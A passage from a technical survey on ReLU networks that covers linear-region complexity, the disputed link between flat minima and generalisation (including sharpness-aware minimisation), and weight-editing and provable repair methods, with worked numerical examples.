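For a single unit relu(w·x − β), the boundary is at β/w, and its density at x is |w|·ρ(w·x), where ρ is the density of the bias β. The factor |w| appears because noise in the bias moves a steep unit's boundary less, so the boundary's possible positions form a narrower, denser band.

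Unlike the frame count, this measure can change under rescaling, because σ stays fixed while the weights grow. With w = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, the density at x = 0.6 is 1.08. Rescaling the unit by 10 makes the density there almost zero, although the boundary is still at 0.5. LC is about 1 in both cases if the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it may change a lot if they are clustered on one side of the boundary.

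Three sets of inequalities connect LC to other properties of the network.

**Total variation.** This is the average length of the output's gradient over the data. Patel and Montúfar prove that

total variation ≤ C/(c·L)·(LC + corrections),

where L is the number of layers and c depends on the noise. C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that follow each layer. Low LC therefore implies gentle average slopes if C is moderate. The bound needs C because larger output weights steepen every slope without changing LC. The converse doesn't follow, because a network with gentle slopes can still have many boundaries near the data.

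The local rank of a layer is the average number of independent directions in which its pre-activations can move when the input changes slightly. If the units' gradients are bounded, low local rank in every layer limits how high LC can be. Conversely, LC plus some corrections is an upper bound on an approximate rank that ignores directions with very little movement. In six runs on synthetic Gaussian data, the correlation between LC and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth.

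**Representation cost** is the smallest weight norm with which the architecture could compute the same function. Patel and Montúfar state that LC is at most a constant times the Lth power of this cost. As stated, the bound cannot hold for every network. For v·relu(x), with data spread evenly between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.05, LC is about 0.5 for every positive v, but the representation cost, √(2v), goes to zero with v. A weaker statement does follow from the formula for LC. If the network's actual weights are small, LC must be low, because a unit's gradient is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices leading to it.

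That agrees with their finding that MNIST networks trained with more weight decay tended to end with lower LC. Weight decay's effect on timing is less clear. In their runs, the late drop seemed to come earlier with more weight decay, while Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay could speed up or delay migration, depending on its strength.

The bound on total variation suggests that delayed robustness occurs because slopes become gentler as LC falls, which makes attacks less effective. For classifiers with a single input, Patel and Montúfar prove that a low enough total variation rules out adversarial examples within a given distance. In an MNIST network whose initial weights were twice the usual size, LC and total variation fell together late in training while robustness rose.

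With initial weights of the usual size, LC still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. The increase is consistent with the theorem because C had grown, but it means that gentler average slopes cannot fully explain the robustness. None of the inequalities bounds the error on new data, and Patel and Montúfar leave such a bound to future work.

### Fewer regions can accompany success or failure

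Several studies from 2026 compare region counts with accuracy. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, examined networks that learn from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar outputs to two altered copies of the same picture. They trained small networks for 100 epochs on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They then used SplineCam to count regions on a plane through three images. The first three methods below use labels and the other four do not:

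| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

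Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. SimCLR on MNIST is the strongest evidence for this, but on both data sets every self-supervised network was less accurate than every supervised one. Within each group, the number of regions doesn't predict accuracy well. On MNIST, MoCo had the most regions of the four self-supervised networks and the lowest accuracy. SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions, but their accuracies differed by more than 11 percentage points.

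A very low region count can be a sign that training is failing. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that normally stops it from giving every image the same output. Within about 150 steps, only around 5% of the initial regions were left. The usual warning sign, a shrinking spread of the network's outputs, began to appear only around step 400. Region counts might therefore give an early warning, at least in networks small enough for exact counting.

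Exact counts in Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, also link a fall in regions to a failure to learn. They scattered points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a network with three layers of 32 units to reproduce the labels. Before training, the square contained about 1,151 regions. The later figures are averages over five runs:

| Training points | Regions after 10,000 epochs | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
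|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 41 |

These differences are much larger than those Hanin and Rolnick found along lines in MNIST networks. Qi and colleagues use the number of random labels to measure task difficulty, and conclude that networks can use fewer regions as tasks get harder. But the number of regions first rises with the number of labels, then falls sharply where the network seems unable to fit them. The network has only about 2,300 weights and biases, probably too few to memorise 5,000 random labels. With 10,000 points it formed no effective decision boundary.

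The optimiser also affects the number of regions. With 5,000 points and 10,000 epochs, training with SGD left 962 regions, compared with 452 for Adam. A low count near the end of training could therefore mean that boundaries have moved to accommodate a good solution, that the network has failed to learn the task, or that the choice of optimiser led to fewer regions.

### Pushing boundaries towards the data

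Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, tried to create more regions near the data by penalising large pre-activations. The penalty is strongest early in training and then fades. If a pre-activation's gradient stays the same, a smaller pre-activation brings the unit's boundary closer to the input. They prove that, apart from degenerate arrangements, each additional boundary that crosses a small neighbourhood adds at least one region there.

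The condition on the gradient matters because shrinking a unit's incoming weights and bias reduces the penalty without moving the unit's boundary. In their toy experiment, though, the penalty did change the partition. They trained a plain and a residual network on 500 points in a square, each with and without batch normalisation. The penalty increased the exact number of regions in all four cases, even though batch normalisation already draws boundaries towards the data.

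On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy early in training for four standard architectures. Final accuracy was similar to or slightly better than with ordinary training. Wei and colleagues did not count regions in these larger networks, so the improvement may have come from better-scaled pre-activations rather than from extra regions. One of the four, a vision transformer, has smooth units and no exact regions, yet its training curves changed in the same way.

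Of these experiments, this one comes closest to moving boundaries on purpose. In the toy results, the networks with more regions also had higher test accuracy for most of training, which is evidence against a simple rule that fewer regions near the data are better. The results don't settle whether late migration causes robustness, because the penalty acts mainly at the start of training and Wei and colleagues measured accuracy and loss, not resistance to attacks.

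### The untested link with sharpness

None of the experiments above measured both the regions and the sharpness of the same network, so they did not test whether local complexity falls as training reaches flatter minima.

Sharpness and the number of regions need not be related, because rescaling changes sharpness without moving any region boundary, and even a stable minimum can have many regions. If the two are correlated, the reason must be how training changes the weights.

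A direct test would measure region migration and sharpness at the same points in training, in networks with and without batch normalisation, using a measure of sharpness that rescaling does not change. Humayun and colleagues suggest studying region migration under sharpness-aware minimisation, which would show whether searching for flat minima also moves the region boundaries. They trained their networks with Adam, so the networks' sharpness when migration began cannot be inferred from the 2/η threshold.

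## Experiments on whether flatness predicts or improves generalisation

Most theorems about flat minima cover networks with one hidden layer, so the evidence for deeper networks comes mostly from experiments. Some researchers test whether sharpness correlates with test error across many trained networks. Others change the training method to favour flatter minima and check whether test error falls.

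A correlation between sharpness and test error does not show that one influences the other, because a training setting such as the step size can affect each separately. If a method that seeks flat minima lowers test error, it may do so for reasons unrelated to flatness.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

Keskar and colleagues compared SGD with small and large batches in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Large batches make it easier to divide the work between processors, but they lowered accuracy on new data by up to 5% and led to markedly sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima and towards flat ones.

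However, over the same number of epochs, batches ten times as large also give a tenth as many updates. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that small-batch training also left the weights farther from their starting point. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports that later experiments removed the accuracy gap by adjusting the number of updates. Batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet when larger step sizes were introduced gradually. Large batches therefore need not generalise badly, but sharpness may still have been part of the original problem, since the new training schedules could also have led to flatter minima.

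In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 measures that might predict generalisation. Sharpness measures predicted it best. Papers in favour of flat minima, including *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), often cite this result.

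That ranking used averages, and a measure with a good average can still mislead someone who changes one particular setting. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) re-examined 24 of the measures with 1.6 million comparisons. For every measure, it found at least one set of training conditions in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Weak and reversed correlations in newer networks

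In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested much larger networks, including transformers. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in the loss when each weight can change by up to an amount proportional to its size. Rescaling multiplies a weight and its permitted change by the same factor, so the measure stays the same. They also computed a version that first standardises the class scores, because otherwise greater confidence can lower a classifier's sharpness.

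Their correlation coefficient, Kendall's τ, is the share of all pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower one. A value of 0.30 means that the sharper network has the higher test error in 65% of pairs, and −0.68 means that it does in only 16%.

| Networks | Number | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
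| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | no useful link on ImageNet, negative on altered versions of it |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 | 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR10 | 200 | −0.68 without standardised scores |

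In their CIFAR10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues included only networks with a training error of at most 1%, so that their sharpness measure would mostly reflect the curvature of the loss rather than any remaining slope.

The BERT networks differed only in their random seeds. They all did about equally well on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, so there was little difference in accuracy to predict. But on one set of examples designed to expose reliance on shortcuts, their error ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness still did not predict it. With 50 networks, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

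The CLIP results show how a training setting can reverse the correlation. Larger step sizes led to flatter minima, but they also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its original, much larger data set. That knowledge helps with sketches and other unusual images, so the step size alone could explain why the flatter networks did worse on them.

Among the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and the same blending of images, but the correlation did not hold between groups. This may be why earlier studies, which often varied settings such as step size and batch size, found more evidence of a link between sharpness and test error.

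A small model in the same paper shows why one measure may not suit every task. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs with coefficients uᵢ·vᵢ, each the product of two weights. If the data are suitably standardised and the allowed weight movements suitably scaled, average adaptive sharpness at an exact fit equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. A small sum is a good sign when the true function uses only a few inputs, but a small maximum is more informative when it uses all of them about equally. Among 200 such models trained on a task with few relevant inputs, average sharpness reached a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the correlation for worst-case sharpness could even be negative.

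### Correcting for more than rescaling

Adaptive sharpness does not account for all the ways a transformer's weights can change without changing its function. An attention layer compares parts of its input using the product of two matrices, Q·Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with Q·A and Kᵀ with A⁻¹·Kᵀ gives the same product. In the special case where A is diagonal, this multiplies each column of Q by a number and divides the matching column of K by the same number.

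Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, treat all weights related in this way as a single point and measure sharpness in the resulting curved space. Their measure reduces to adaptive sharpness in a first approximation, but the higher-order terms were crucial. In large vision transformers and language models, their measure correlated more strongly with generalisation than any earlier one that they knew of.

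The weak correlations in transformers may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of measure. That would not explain the ResNet results, because ResNets have no attention layers. A strong negative correlation between sharpness and test error would still make sharpness useful for prediction, but only a positive correlation supports the idea that flat minima generalise better.

The same ambiguity affects LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning language models by adding the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have hardly studied how sharpness relates to generalisation with LoRA.

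A measure that is invariant to rescaling can still be unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every path through a network and does not change under rescaling. They trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on FashionMNIST. Once the network had fitted the training data, the path norm slowly fell with SGD but kept rising with Adam at the same step size, although test error was similar. The path norm does not measure sharpness, so this result is only a caution against relying on invariance.

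### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM tries to minimise the largest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that largest loss exactly would take too long, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights θ.
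2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖. If the loss were linear nearby, these would be the worst weights within that distance.
3. Compute the gradient at the new weights.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary downhill step there, using the gradient from step 3.

The single-unit network v·relu(w·x) can be trained with SAM on one point, x = 1 with target 1, using half the squared error as the loss. At w = 2 and v = 0.6, the output is 1.2 and the gradient is 0.12 for w and 0.40 for v. SAM first moves the weights uphill along this gradient by a distance ρ = 0.1, to w = 2.03 and v = 0.70. There the output is 1.41 and the gradient is 0.29 for w and 0.83 for v. SAM then subtracts a multiple of this second gradient from the original weights.

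With very small steps, ordinary gradient descent leaves w² − v² unchanged, while SAM moves it towards zero. SAM therefore brings the two weights towards equal magnitude, where this network computes relu(x) with the least sharpness. In this example SAM can lower the sharpness without changing any prediction, so a fall in sharpness during SAM training does not prove that the function has become simpler.

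SAM often improves accuracy. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, it raised ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 72.0% to 79.4%, and from 88.6% to 90.8% when they also used data augmentation. These are averages over ten runs, and each SAM run had the same initial weights and order of data as the run without SAM that it was compared with. For language models, Bahri and colleagues reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) that SAM improved fine-tuning at all four model sizes they tried. SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the training time, though an approximation reduced this to about 1.2 times the time without SAM.

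### Does flatness explain the gains?

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested SAM on a task with known flattest solutions. It is the task that Harwani later used, in which the label is the product of the first two inputs. They used 30 inputs, 100 training examples and squared loss, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Small changes to a network with one hidden layer gave very different results:

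| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases in the first layer | no | no |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

The middle column lists theorems. The first applies when there are somewhat more training examples than inputs, and the batch normalisation result applies to a specially structured training set.

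Biases matter because they let a unit respond to a single training example, whereas a unit without a bias is on for about half of all possible inputs. At an exact fit, the squared weight gradient at an example x with label y is at least 2·|y|·√(‖x‖² + 1). Harwani compared a network that memorises the examples with one that computes the correct rule. With suitably balanced weights, both reach this lower bound, but the memorising network fails on almost all of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

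In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. SAM's test performance declined after 4,000 epochs.

The most surprising case is layer normalisation, which here divides each example's hidden outputs by their overall length. SAM learned the rule almost perfectly, even though the memorising and correct solutions are again equally flat. Something else about SAM's path through the weights must have favoured the correct solution, but Wen and colleagues did not identify it. In a second run, they limited the size of the first-layer weights so that SAM could not lower the sharpness simply by enlarging them, and the network still generalised.

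Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM's gains in image classifiers often came with higher sharpness. On CIFAR10, SAM raised relative flatness (where larger values mean sharper minima) from 35 to 75. The most accurate networks, which combined SAM with augmentation, had a relative flatness of 4,971. Weight decay alone also increased sharpness but barely changed accuracy. On the harder TinyImageNet dataset, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the two sharpness measures that were feasible to compute.

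These comparisons control for rescaling but not for confidence. The plain networks fitted almost every CIFAR10 training image, while those trained with SAM and augmentation fitted about 98%. The plain networks were also much more overconfident on test images. With cross-entropy, near-certainty on the training data makes both relative flatness and the other rescaling-invariant measure very small, so the plain networks may have looked flat because they were overconfident.

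A simpler experiment in the same paper does show that a minimum can be sharper without memorisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. A narrow gap requires either a steeper function or less confident predictions, and both increase sharpness. Random labels produced much sharper minima still, so high sharpness can indicate memorisation but doesn't prove it.

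### Sharpness-aware training of language models

SAM has done worse in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. The following results are for a model with 24 million parameters. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, and lower values are better throughout:

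| Training method | Loss on new text | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM had the lowest top eigenvalue but the highest loss. Singh and colleagues report that repeated runs varied only in about the fourth decimal place, so the differences in loss, though small, are probably not due to variation between runs.

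The explanation uses the chain rule, which splits the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights into two factors: how the outputs respond to the weights, and how the loss responds to the outputs. SAM's uphill move changes both factors. In vision transformers the two changes contributed similar amounts to the reduction in sharpness, but in language models the change in the second factor dominated. A model can lower that part of the sharpness by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are right.

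Functional-SAM therefore takes the first factor from the shifted weights and the second from the original weights. In the single-unit example, it multiplies the output gradient at the shifted weights, 2.03 for v and 0.70 for w, by the original error of 0.2. The resulting gradient is 0.41 for v and 0.14 for w, much closer to the ordinary gradient than SAM's is. Preconditioning also adjusts the uphill move to match the scaling that Adam applies to each weight.

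The combined method achieved a lower loss than AdamW at every model size in the main comparison, with 2.61 against 2.63 for the largest model. Each method ran for the same number of steps, but the combined method uses about twice as much computation per step. The models were also trained on each batch of text only once, so they had little chance to memorise it and there was hardly any generalisation gap to close. The improvement probably reflects better learning overall, rather than the smaller generalisation gap that flat minima are supposed to provide.

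The two sets of results are compatible because Bahri and colleagues' gains came from fine-tuning, where the weights move less and the data set is usually much smaller. More recent work extends SAM to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train models to reason. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) suggests that SAM's correction can stop training from increasingly favouring some correct answers over others. This would keep the model's answers varied, but it does not show whether the model makes fewer errors on new problems.

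### How the experiments compare with the theorems

The results agree most clearly about units that respond to very few examples. Liang and colleagues proved that flat networks can memorise arbitrary labels when the inputs lie on a sphere, as they do in Wen and colleagues' task. The theorem shows only that such networks exist. Wen and colleagues found that training with a method designed to find flat minima can produce a network that fails to generalise.

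Studies also agree that a model's confidence can affect how flat a minimum is. Qiao and Wang proved that a classifier with logistic loss can fit random labels at an arbitrarily flat minimum by making its outputs larger. Singh and colleagues found a related problem in language models that choose among thousands of possible next words: SAM lowered sharpness mainly through the outputs' effect on the loss.

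The stability theorems also predict that larger steps rule out sharper minima. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed this pattern, but they measured adaptive sharpness, whereas the theorems concern the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In fine-tuning, they found that the flatter minima reached with larger steps can perform worse on unfamiliar data.

Most of the other results do not test the theorems directly, because the strongest positive theorems apply to squared loss and one hidden layer, while the large image and language experiments use cross-entropy and many layers. The spike network rules out a similar guarantee for deeper networks in general, so the theory gives no general prediction for a ResNet.

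Which network counts as flatter can also depend on the sharpness measure. In Singh and colleagues' table, networks trained with Functional-SAM have a larger top Hessian eigenvalue than those trained with SAM, but a smaller trace. PAC-Bayes bounds, another family of theorems, depend on how random changes to the weights affect the loss. Wen and colleagues point out that bounds for more general networks usually include other quantities, such as the size of the weights or the number of parameters. If those terms are large, a very flat network can still have a weak guarantee.

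A negative correlation between flatness and generalisation is compatible with an upper bound on test error, because the bound limits how badly any sufficiently flat network can do, and flatter networks may still do worse than sharper ones within that limit. The stability theorems also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so they do not apply to the sketches and altered photographs on which flatter CLIP networks did worse.

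## What a weight edit changes, and repairs built on linear regions

Changing a network's weights to correct its output at one input usually changes its output at other inputs too. For small edits, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights determine the size of these other changes. Several repair methods use linear regions to calculate these changes exactly, and one confines the correction to a single region.

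### The first-order rule

Let θ be the weights we are willing to edit. A small change δ in θ changes the output at x by about ∇θf(x)·δ. Many choices of δ would shift the output at x by a desired amount Δ, and the shortest one points along the gradient:

δ = Δ·∇θf(x) / ‖∇θf(x)‖².

Any component at right angles to the gradient would make δ longer without helping at x. At another input x′, this edit shifts the output by about

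Δ·K(x, x′) / K(x, x), where K(x, x′) = ∇θf(x)·∇θf(x′).

Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. Gradient descent on a single example moves the weights in the same direction, so the first small step of ordinary fine-tuning follows the same rule.

Suppose we want to lower the two-unit network's output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 2.0 by changing only its two output weights. The gradient with respect to those weights is the two unit outputs, (1.7, 0.9), so K(x, x) = 1.7² + 0.9² = 3.70. The smallest edit lowers the weights from 1 each to 0.72 and 0.85.

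| Input | Units on | Unit outputs | K with (0.9, 0.9) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | A and B | (1.7, 0.9) | 3.70 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | A and B | (0.1, 1.7) | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.52 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | A | (0.9, 0) | 1.53 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| (0.9, 0) | B | (0, 1.8) | 1.62 | 1.80 | 1.54 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output falls by 0.28 at (0.9, 0.1), which is in the same region as the edited input. It falls by nearly as much outside that region, by 0.25 at (0.1, 0.9) and 0.26 at (0.9, 0). An edit to the output weights affects other inputs through the active units they share with the edited input, even when they are in different regions.

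The rule is exact here because the output is linear in the output weights. If we edit all the weights and biases together, K(x, x) is 8.94, and the same formula brings the output to 2.03 instead of 2.00. The small error arises because the output depends on the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and the edit changes both at once.

Rescaling a unit also changes an edit's side effects. If we first rescale unit A by 10, which leaves the function unchanged, the smallest edit to the output weights lowers the output by 0.32 at (0.1, 0.9) and by only 0.003 at (0.9, 0). Because A's outputs are now larger, changing its outgoing weight has the most effect on the network's output, so nearly all of the correction comes from that weight. The same edit can therefore have different side effects in two networks with identical regions and outputs.

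### When an edit moves a boundary

Changing a unit's incoming weights or bias moves the boundary where the unit switches on or off. Suppose we make the same correction at (0.9, 0.9) by lowering only unit A's bias, from −1 to −1.6. The gradient of the output with respect to this bias is 1 where A is on and 0 elsewhere, so the first-order rule predicts that the output falls by 0.6 across the 75% of the square where A was on.

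However, the boundary moves from x1 + 2·x2 = 1 to x1 + 2·x2 = 1.6. A stays on over only 45% of the square, where the output falls by exactly 0.6. Between the old and new boundaries, A switches off, and the output falls by whatever A used to contribute. At (0.9, 0.1), A had contributed 0.1, so the output drops from 1.8 to 1.7, while the rule predicts 1.2. The rule can also predict too small a change. Raising A's bias switches A on at some inputs where its gradient was zero and the rule predicted no change.

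*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves how far the linear prediction holds when steering a network with one hidden layer. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden units' pre-activations, which is equivalent to changing their biases. As the strength of the steering grows, the output at each input changes exactly linearly until a steered unit switches at that input. After that, the output is continuous and piecewise linear. In the bias edit above, the first switch comes after a change of 0.1 at (0.9, 0.1), but only after 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9). Whether a similar result holds for deeper networks is still open.

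### What flatness adds

When a network fits n training inputs exactly under squared loss, the n × n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Hessian, because both matrices are built from the same n weight gradients. K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is the squared length of the weight gradient at xᵢ, so by the earlier bound it is at most n·λ, where λ is the sharpness.

That limit tells us how large an edit must be. Shifting the output at x by Δ takes a weight change of length at least |Δ|/√K(x, x), to first order, so at a very flat minimum it takes a large change to alter the output at a training input. The side effects depend on the other entries of the matrix. Here are two extreme cases with 100 training inputs, where K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is 10 for every input:

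| | K is zero between different inputs | K is 10 between all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 10 | 10 |
| Sharpness | 0.1 | 10 |
| Weight change needed to shift one output by 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Shift at the other 99 training inputs | 0 | 1 |

The trace is the same, yet one network has perfectly local edits and in the other every edit moves all the outputs together. The largest eigenvalue does distinguish them, by a factor of n. More generally, the root-mean-square shift across the training inputs is at most

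|Δ|·√(λ / K(x, x)),

again to first order, and both columns of the table reach this limit exactly. What matters is the sharpness relative to the squared gradient at the edited input. Making every gradient ten times smaller divides λ and K(x, x) by 100, which gives a much flatter minimum with the same side effects.

Harwani's memorising network belongs in the first column. Its edits are local, but only because none of its units is active at a new input, so a correction made through them has no effect on new inputs.

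Flatness is also less informative about the edits people usually want to make, which correct a network's output at an input it gets wrong. If the network fits its training data exactly, that input must be a new one. The formula above still limits the damage at the training inputs, provided the gradient at the edited input is not too small, but it does not limit the damage at other new inputs. In the spike network from the section on flat minima, setting the last unit's outgoing weight v to zero removes the spike and leaves both training outputs unchanged, as zero sharpness would suggest, but it changes the function over half of the interval between them. That change is welcome, but sharpness would also be zero if it were not.

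### Separating activations from values

A weight in a ReLU network helps determine both the affine function in a region and where the region ends. Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this "coupling" and say it makes repair hard to compute. Even when only one layer can change, finding weights that correct the network's outputs on a given set of inputs is NP-hard, because the formula for the output changes whenever a unit switches on or off.

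Their solution is a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the weights:

1. The activation copy processes the input in the ordinary way and records which units are on.
2. The value copy processes the same input, but each of its units follows the recorded on/off state and ignores the sign of its own pre-activation.
3. An edit changes one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy alone.

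Before the edit, the two copies are identical and the network computes its original function. The edit does not move the regions, and the output at every input is exactly linear in the change to the edited layer. A requirement such as "this image must score highest for the digit 7" becomes a set of linear inequalities. In polynomial time, a linear programme either finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies them all or shows that no such change exists.

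Which edit is smallest depends on how we measure a change. The linear programme can minimise either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. If we minimise the sum when editing the two-unit network's output weights, the whole correction goes through unit A, whose output weight falls by 0.35. The output at (0.9, 0) then stays at 1.8, but the output at (0.1, 0.9) falls by 0.32, more than under the edit with the shortest length.

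Decoupling can make the network's output discontinuous. Suppose we lower A's bias by 0.6 in the value copy only. The activation copy still switches A on at x1 + 2·x2 = 1, but just past that line A now contributes about −0.6 instead of a number close to zero. At (0.5, 0.25), which lies on the line, the output jumps from 0.75 on one side to 0.15 on the other. Editing the output layer avoids this problem because no unit switches after it.

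Fixed regions also allow repairs over infinitely many inputs, such as all the points in a polytope. An affine function maps a polytope into a convex set exactly when it maps every corner into that set. A repair can therefore cut the polytope along the region boundaries and require the output to lie in the convex set at every corner of every piece. In practice, the number of pieces limits this method to lines and planes. Even 100 lines, each joining a clean MNIST digit to a foggy version of it, produced 16,024 corners.

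Repairing the last layer at those corners raised accuracy on foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered it on clean ones by 5.9 percentage points. The better of two fine-tuning runs gained more on foggy digits (60 points) and lost less on clean ones (3.2 points), but it gave no guarantee along the lines. The other fine-tuning run lost 31.4 points on clean digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method is more reliable here, but it does not always improve accuracy more.

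They also repaired a small image classifier on 752 photographs, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly. A complete repair was possible in seven of its ten layers and provably impossible in two, and the computation for the last layer timed out. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points for fine-tuning. This comparison slightly favours the repair method, because they chose the best layer using the same photographs, about 500 of them, on which they measured the drop in accuracy.

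The clearest result comes from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of these networks breaks a known safety rule. Repairing it on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other points where it had broken the rule. The repair introduced no errors at 5,466 points that had been correct, while fine-tuning introduced errors at 650 of them.

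### Patching one region

A different approach leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction that acts only in the faulty region. Fu and Li (2021) introduced this method, called REASSURE, in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. The two-unit network comes from their paper, where they require its output to stay between 0 and 2 over the whole square. The output of 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9) breaks that requirement. The repair has three steps.

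The repair first finds the region containing the faulty input. Each unit's on/off state at that input gives one linear inequality, and together the inequalities describe the region. In this example, the region is the part of the square where both units are on, with corners at (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0).

The method solves for an affine patch, a function p(x) = c·x + d such that f + p meets the requirement throughout the region and the largest value of |p| there is as small as possible. Checking the corners of the region would make this a linear programme, but a region in many dimensions can have exponentially many corners. Fu and Li therefore use linear programming duality, which replaces the worst case over the region with a modest number of extra variables.

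For the example, they give the patch −x1/2 − x2/2, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. This is a slip, because the patch also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, below the permitted range. The patch (3 − 5·x1 − 5·x2)/7 keeps the output within both limits. Its largest change is also 1, at the corner (1, 1). No repair can make the largest change smaller, because the output at that corner is 3 and must come down to 2.

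**Gate the patch.** A small extra network g equals 1 in the region and drops to 0 just outside it, at a rate set by a parameter γ. If M is an upper bound on |p| over the whole input space, the correction added to the network is

h(x) = relu(p(x) + M·g(x) − M) − relu(−p(x) + M·g(x) − M).

Where g is 1, this equals relu(p) − relu(−p), which is p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so h is 0. The result is still a continuous ReLU network.

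With γ = 10, the gate closes completely once either unit's pre-activation falls to −0.1, which happens within 0.045 of the region's boundary. The outputs at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0) therefore stay at 0.9 and 1.8, whereas the edit to the output weights changed both. Inside the region, the patch lowers the output everywhere except at one corner, even though only about 30% of the region broke the requirement. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, it lowers the output from 1.8, which was acceptable, to 1.51.

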